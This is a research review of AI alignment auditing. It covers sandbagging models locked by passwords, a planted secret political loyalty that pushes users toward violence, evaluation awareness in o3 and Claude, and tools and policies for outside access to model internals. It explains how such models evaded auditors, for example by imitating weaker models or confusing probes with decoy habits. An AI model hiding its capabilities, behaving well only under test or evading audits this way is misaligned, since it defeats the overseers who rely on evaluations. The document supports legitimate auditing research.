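Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often a tool leads auditors to accuse a normal model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included normal models in its test for sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during an evaluation. One team fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

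A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompting and linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three normal models as sandbaggers. The team that made the models had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate errors looked like genuine mistakes.

The probes did better than the black-box methods on one sandbagger, flagging it across many tasks. But they also flagged the double negatives, and the auditors couldn't tell which flags to trust. The auditors had access to the activations, but they had no reliable way to calibrate a probe for models with unfamiliar behavior.

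In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, and the auditors found the sandbagger they had missed. But normal models sometimes improved too, so fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and the final score was still only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

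### A secret loyalty that black-box audits missed

Lamerton and Roger tested a behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged extreme action, such as political violence. The training examples showed the model refusing in similar conversations about other politicians or with users who didn't hold such views.

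The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the extreme views and 1% of conversations about another politician. In ordinary chats, the models' token probabilities barely differed from those of the original models.

Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques at several levels of prior knowledge: direct questioning, prefilled replies, prefilled private notes, raw text completion, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

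| What the auditor knows | Detection rate on the three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% with every technique |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% with every technique |
| Also the circumstances that trigger the loyalty | 0% with every technique |
| The favoured politician, but not the circumstances | 10–17% with direct questioning, 0–13% with the others |

Each rate comes from only 30 replies, so a technique that works 5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of failing on all 30. But all five techniques failed on all three models at each of the first three levels, so none of them can have been very effective.

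Petri's automated conversations also did not distinguish the loyal models from the originals at those levels. When the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the loyalty appeared in 40–50% of conversations. Even then, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor has to compare any suspicious model with a normal one.

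An auditor could in principle test every combination of politician and possible trigger. With 100 politicians, 50 triggers and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this impractical unless the auditor can narrow down the candidates.

The black-box audits failed, but the study tested no tools that use the model's internals, so it doesn't show whether white-box audits would have succeeded. Lamerton and Roger think they might have, because earlier research found that simple linear probes could detect some backdoored models. A probe or oracle could still miss the loyalty if the auditor never gives the model a text that activates it.

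They did find access to the training data useful. They diluted the harmful examples with ordinary chats, trained new models on the mixtures, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. Even one such example would give an auditor good reason to investigate further, so for this threat the training data may be more useful than the weights.

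### Models that recognise tests

Another argument for internal access concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro's work implies that a model with this ability may behave well only in tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's reasoning and activations, and describes several cases in which researchers read or changed signs of evaluation awareness.

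| Model | What researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Removed reasoning about being tested | Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Inserted such reasoning | Covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Suppressed internal directions related to evaluation awareness | Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Looked for awareness in activations, using probes and a tool that puts activations into words | Found it 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning |

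The o3 experiments are the clearest evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour, because the researchers altered the model's reasoning and its behaviour changed in the expected direction both times. They needed to see and edit the model's chain of thought, but they didn't need its activations. This is less than full white-box access but more than API customers usually get.

The experiments on Claude required internal access. However, suppressing a direction may have side effects, so an increase in bad behaviour could come from disturbing the model in general rather than from suppressing that particular direction. Comparing the result with equally large changes in random directions would help to separate these two explanations.

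The difference between 6.5% and 0.8% suggests that reading the chain of thought misses most cases. But it is hard to know how many of the extra cases are false alarms, because nobody has an independent record of when the model recognised a test without saying so. Apollo Research also cites Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into written explanations. These explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Their accuracy is uncertain for the same reason as that of activation oracles.

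Apollo Research goes beyond this evidence when it states that activations provide a signal that is harder to suppress through training than outputs. In the sandbagging game, training a model to use double negatives was enough to confuse probes, and Cooney and colleagues' linear probe did little better than guessing on models fine-tuned to hide something. Apollo Research also tests unreleased models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

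Its central argument is still strong. Running more conversations doesn't solve the problem if the model recognises them all as tests, but evaluators can measure how much that recognition affects the result by editing the model's reasoning or suppressing the internal signs that it has recognised a test.

### How realistic planted behaviours are

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small, interpretable part of the model's internal representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually during training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* reports one case where training biased a model's activations towards its secret word, which made internal tools unrealistically effective.

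Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects the success of internal tools. They gave small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk with seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the methods ranked differently from one quirk to another.

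The most realistic training method built the quirk into the data that OLMo's developers had used for preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In nearly every case, activation oracles and steering had their worst or second-worst results on models trained this way. Quirks were also harder to find when a model had learned them from another model's replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones.

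The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model's activations with those of the original model before the quirk was added. An auditor of a commercial model may have no earlier version that differs only in the behaviour of interest. Success rates from these comparisons could therefore overstate what internal access would achieve in practice.

Careless training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" according to a secret rule. Some could no longer explain their decisions, which puts black-box auditors at an unfair disadvantage. In another set of models, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour when the model had kept more of its general abilities.

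They also trained medical models with biases related to patients' race, gender or age, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three internal tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Black-box audits were more successful when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79), so internal tools have less to add in those cases.

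One remedy they suggest is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the fine-tuned one, and q sets how much of the fine-tuning remains. In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong. Reducing q further brought the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning closer to the original model's, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak for the test.

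Accidents in training can also affect a benchmark. An error in AuditBench's data caused some models to add an invented user message after their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about 20% of the audit transcripts they checked. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

There is less evidence about behaviours that nobody planted. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and, in Claude 4, a "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic had not deliberately trained. It found that state through conversation alone, but the model displayed it openly. Researchers have no complete list of the unplanted behaviours a model conceals to check against, so they can't calculate what share of them either kind of audit misses.

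Results from planted behaviours apply more directly to deliberate tampering than to deception that develops during ordinary training, because the latter may leave different traces in the model's activations. Someone who wanted a model with a secret loyalty might train it much as Lamerton and Roger did, although an attacker with more skill or better data could make the loyalty harder to detect.

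## Giving outsiders access to internals without releasing the weights

Companies with closed models are unlikely to hand their weights to auditors, but outsiders can study a model's internals without a copy of the weights by running their experiments on the company's server. The table shows what outsiders can do with each of four kinds of access.

| Route | Reading activations | Changing activations | Gradients | Fine-tuning |
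|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution on a research service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weight updates and training loops, on a copy |
| Capture tools inside a serving engine | Yes | With some tools | No | No |
| Supervised work at the company | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |
| The company runs the auditor's code | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |

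### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts large open-weight models for researchers free of charge, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. Northeastern University developed it in partnership with a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains. Researchers reach it through a Python library called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how an experiment runs:

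1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names points in the model and specifies what to read or change there.
2. NNsight records these operations as an "intervention graph" instead of running them, and sends the graph to the server.
3. The server, which already has the model in memory, runs the prompt and carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
4. It returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

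In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 at the end of the prompt "The truth is the". The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

Many researchers can share one loaded model, because the server applies each person's changes only to that person's run. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each needs a separate copy of the model.

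Doing the analysis on the server also avoids large downloads. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 0.26 MB per token across the model's 32 layers in a 16-bit format, so 1,000 texts of 500 tokens produce 131 GB of activations. If the server applies a probe, it can return 1,000 scores instead, one per text.

The European counterpart, eDIF, lets researchers download activations instead. In a six-week trial at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, 16 researchers used it on models with up to 70 billion parameters (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, *eDIF*, 2025). Activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods. Some activation downloads took 30 minutes, and models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed. About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, but few participants responded.

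Both services address a shortage of hardware more than a lack of permission, since anyone may download the models they host. The shortage affects which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on the MMLU knowledge test, when the best open models scored much higher.

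The same method could work for closed models. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to probe a model "without taking custody of the weights", and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt it.

### Why a shared batch makes capture hard

At every step, an inference engine such as vLLM stacks the tokens from all the requests in a batch into one table of activations, with one row per token. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, explains that a row has no fixed owner. Requests arrive and finish at different times, and the engine may split a long prompt over several steps. Here are two consecutive steps, counting each request's tokens from 0:

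| Row | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Request A, token 12 | Request B, token 4 |
| 1 | Request B, token 0 | Request B, token 5 |
| 2 | Request B, token 1 | Request C, token 8 |
| 3 | Request B, token 2 | Request D, token 0 |
| 4 | Request B, token 3 | Request D, token 1 |
| 5 | Request C, token 7 | Request D, token 2 |

A tool that kept reading row 5 would mix the activations of two customers. The tool must instead use the engine's schedule to work out the owner of every row at each step. Before the second step, the engine had processed four tokens of request B and scheduled two more, so B's rows must hold tokens 4 and 5, counting from zero.

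Even the right row may not contain the value the researcher wants. In Llama models, vLLM delays adding an MLP's output to the residual stream until the next layer begins, so each layer returns the two parts separately. A simple capture tool would save the MLP output and mislabel it as the residual stream. Attention shares are even harder to capture, because the usual fast attention routine computes them in small blocks and never writes them to the GPU's main memory.

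Another obstacle is the CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that the engine replays without returning to Python, so capture code written in Python doesn't run during a replay. Turning CUDA graphs off solves this but slows the server. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) found in *OrigaMI* that steering a single layer increased the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, neither of which uses CUDA graphs.

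Finally, the captured data has to leave the GPU through a connection with limited bandwidth. While it waits, it takes up memory that the engine could use to serve more requests.

### What the 2026 tools do about it

Khatri's tool, Undercurrent, recalculates the owner of each row at every step and adds the two parts of the residual stream together. It can also stop a request when a probe flags it, although at least one more token usually gets through. The operator must still turn off CUDA graphs.

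Three other tools put their operations inside the recorded graph. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which copies activations to a GPU buffer and moves them to ordinary memory while the model keeps running. vLLM Hook, an IBM project described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), can capture activations or steer the model. OrigaMI can do both and lets the operator choose which requests each operation affects.

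| Tool | What it can do | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undercurrent | Read activations, stop a request | No GPU figure |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Read activations, steer | "Small", with no figure |
| DMI-Lib | Read activations | 0.4–6.8% in offline batches, about 6% in moderate online use |
| OrigaMI | Read activations, steer, steer only when a condition holds | 1.84% of throughput on average for simple tools |

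The percentages come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so they don't show which tool is fastest. Yu and colleagues found that an earlier version of vLLM Hook multiplied the wait for the first token by 10 to 15, but that version prevented the engine from using CUDA graphs.

The model slows down sharply when researchers want more data. Running SAEs on five layers with OrigaMI reduced throughput by up to 29.9%, partly because the SAEs left less memory for customers' requests. Processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal with all 325 of DMI-Lib's capture points switched on. The operator can avoid such delays by letting DMI-Lib skip some requests, but the researcher then gets incomplete data.

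OrigaMI limits the overhead of providing attention shares by keeping only those above a threshold. The shares for one token in one head sum to one, so at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, however long the text is. In a test with long prompts, this method reduced throughput by 5.2%, while calculating the shares a second time reduced it by 19.9%.

Companies already read internals in live services. Blum and colleagues cite Google's use of probes to detect misuse of Gemini and Anthropic's tests of probes on real traffic. Letting an outsider's code read internals in a live service is riskier. OrigaMI doesn't strictly separate the memory of different tools, so a company would have to check an auditor's code carefully or run it on a server that isn't serving customers.

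### Working on site, or sending code to the company

An auditor who works on the company's own machines could in principle do everything its researchers can. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call on-site work the preferred format but say it is currently unfeasible. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited version, in which part of the audit team sees the most sensitive information on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

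The company can also run the auditor's code itself and return the results. This is a form of what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, the ability to run arbitrary processes on a system without copying its parameters. An auditor might write and debug a probing experiment on an open model, then send it to the company, which would train and test the probe on the closed model.

Having the company run an auditor's code suits planned experiments better than exploration, because each new idea requires another exchange with the company's staff. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the code unaltered on the right model, unless hardware attestation confirms it.

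### What outside evaluators receive

Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often have only black-box access and that they get days instead of weeks for their tests. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also receive limited technical information, which is often impossible to verify. Charnock and colleagues see some recent improvement, with longer evaluations and more access to chains of thought.

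Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, without special access. When companies grant more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract whose terms stay private, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. They write that access policies vary widely between companies, some of which give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

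Evaluators such as Apollo Research want more access. Members of its staff helped write the report by Brundage and colleagues, as did staff of METR, another evaluator.

### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. A code of practice sets out how developers can meet this duty. Companies that sign the code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel and colleagues). Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions of the model without safety measures.

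According to Charnock and colleagues, the "appropriate" access that the code leaves undefined may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. They match these three standards to levels of access:

- **Best practice:** black-box access with minimal information, perhaps for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **The state of the art:** grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater capabilities.
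- **More innovative processes:** white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step-change in capabilities or when the decision to release depends on the result.

This is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. If the interpretation is right, a company can meet the lowest standard without showing an evaluator any activations.

Hurel and colleagues use the same levels but separate reading a model's internals from changing them. An evaluator at the middle level can read selected activations and fine-tune the model, but only the highest level includes full rights to change its internals. Activation patching and steering would probably require the highest level, so a middle-level evaluator could show that a model represents something but not that the model uses it.

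### Developers' objections

The most serious objection is that access could help someone steal the model. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, manipulation of the model, stolen credentials and persistent access. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could learn to bypass safety filters or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another.

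Keeping the weights on the company's servers prevents direct copying, but someone with unlimited access to activations could solve for the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix that turns an MLP's 14,336 neuron values into 4,096 outputs takes up 117 MB in a 16-bit format. An outsider could approximately recover this matrix from its inputs and outputs for 14,336 sufficiently varied tokens, which is about 530 MB of data.

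A secure service therefore has to limit what leaves the server. It could train probes and SAEs there and return only scores, averages and the effects of interventions. Most experiments in the earlier sections need little more than that, but a researcher who can't inspect raw activations may miss mistakes in the analysis.

Charnock and colleagues propose further safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and supervised document rooms. They think such measures can probably control the risks. Secure enclaves, which protect data while a computer processes it, are less ready because they still require all parties to be online at the same time and are not yet efficient enough for large models.

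The objection about staff time is harder to answer because each safeguard takes more of it. Companies may lack people with the right experience, or those people may be busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Remote execution can also save staff time, since a company can set it up once for many evaluators, while on-site work needs supervision every time.

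### Whether a second auditor could repeat the work

To reproduce a reading, a second auditor needs the same checkpoint, number format and engine, possibly years later.

Two researchers who use the same hosted model avoid the differences that arise when each loads it separately. They can also save an intervention graph and rerun exactly the same experiment. But the host can change the model or the software. Heithoff and colleagues replaced some models during their trial to meet users' needs. They plan to keep the server running for selected users and to study how quantisation and splitting a model across GPUs affect internal readings.

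NDIF (2025) invited researchers to join a pilot for loading additional models on request, including checkpoints from different points in training. If a paper records a model's commit hash, a second researcher could request the same files, as long as they are still online or someone has kept a copy.

Capture tools can make reproduction harder. Yu and colleagues found that most of DMI-Lib's capture points left the output of Qwen3-0.6B exactly the same, but those for queries and keys changed it in BF16. Capturing a value forces the engine to write it to memory in BF16, whereas the engine might otherwise have kept it in FP32 until the next operation. The change disappeared when the whole model ran in FP32. A second auditor therefore needs to know which values the first one captured and which version of the engine they used. Undercurrent supports only one minor version of vLLM at a time.

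Khatri checked that Undercurrent reads the same quantity in vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Residual stream readings from the two engines agreed to within 0.1%. The test used tiny models with random weights in FP32, so it rules out reading the wrong quantity but doesn't show how closely the engines agree for a large model in BF16.

For a closed model, only the company can keep the checkpoint available. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need to keep access to models after newer ones replace them, so that others can repeat their tests. Neither working on-site nor sending code to the company provides this access unless the contract requires it.

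Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want findings to expire automatically when those conditions change. This would stop a company from using an old audit to vouch for a new model, but it wouldn't help anyone check whether the original finding was correct.

Old weights are easy to store, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB in a 16-bit format. Running the model is more expensive. The eDIF trial needed five 48 GB GPUs for a model of that size, and a company would also have to preserve a working copy of the software. Instead of keeping the model running all the time, the company could store the weights and software together and load them when an auditor asks, much as NDIF proposed for open models in its pilot.
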